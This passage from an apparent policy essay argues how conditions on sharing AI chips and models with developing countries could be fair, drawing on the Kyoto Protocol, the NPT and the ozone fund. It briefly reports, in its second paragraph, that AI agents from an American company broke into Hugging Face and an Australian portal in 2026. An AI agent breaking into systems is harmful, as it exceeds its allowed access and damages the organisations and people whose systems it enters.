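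Earlier technology transfers give some grounds for this fear. Many projects that brought green technology to developing countries under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, carried intellectual property terms that made it harder for those countries to adapt the technology. Similar terms for AI could forbid a country from building a competing model, which would do more to protect the supplier's business than to protect safety.

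The conditions could also burden the wrong countries. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal in 2026 belonged to an American company. If inspectors had to visit a modest cluster in Kenya but not the company's much larger ones, Kenyans could fairly compare the arrangement to the NPT. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes that AI governance adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which all countries have duties but richer ones must do more. For AI, the countries with the most powerful systems would have the strictest duties.

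Conditions are easiest to justify when they match the danger. Internet access, farming tools and training for engineers pose little risk, so withholding them would mainly hurt people who have no influence over their government's AI policy. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now by sharing digital infrastructure and narrow tools, partly to build trust. A cluster of 30,000 chips or a model that can attack power grids is dangerous in any country, so American and Chinese developers should face the same checks as foreign recipients.

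Recipients would also need protection from suppliers. The ozone fund's voting rule is a useful model because neither rich nor developing countries can outvote the other group. In an AI agreement, suppliers could also promise not to cut off access for reasons unrelated to safety, and a neutral panel could decide whether a country had broken its commitments. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes this unlikely for now. Washington and Beijing could still agree between themselves on minimum conditions for supplying chips, but recipients would have good reason to distrust rules made without them.
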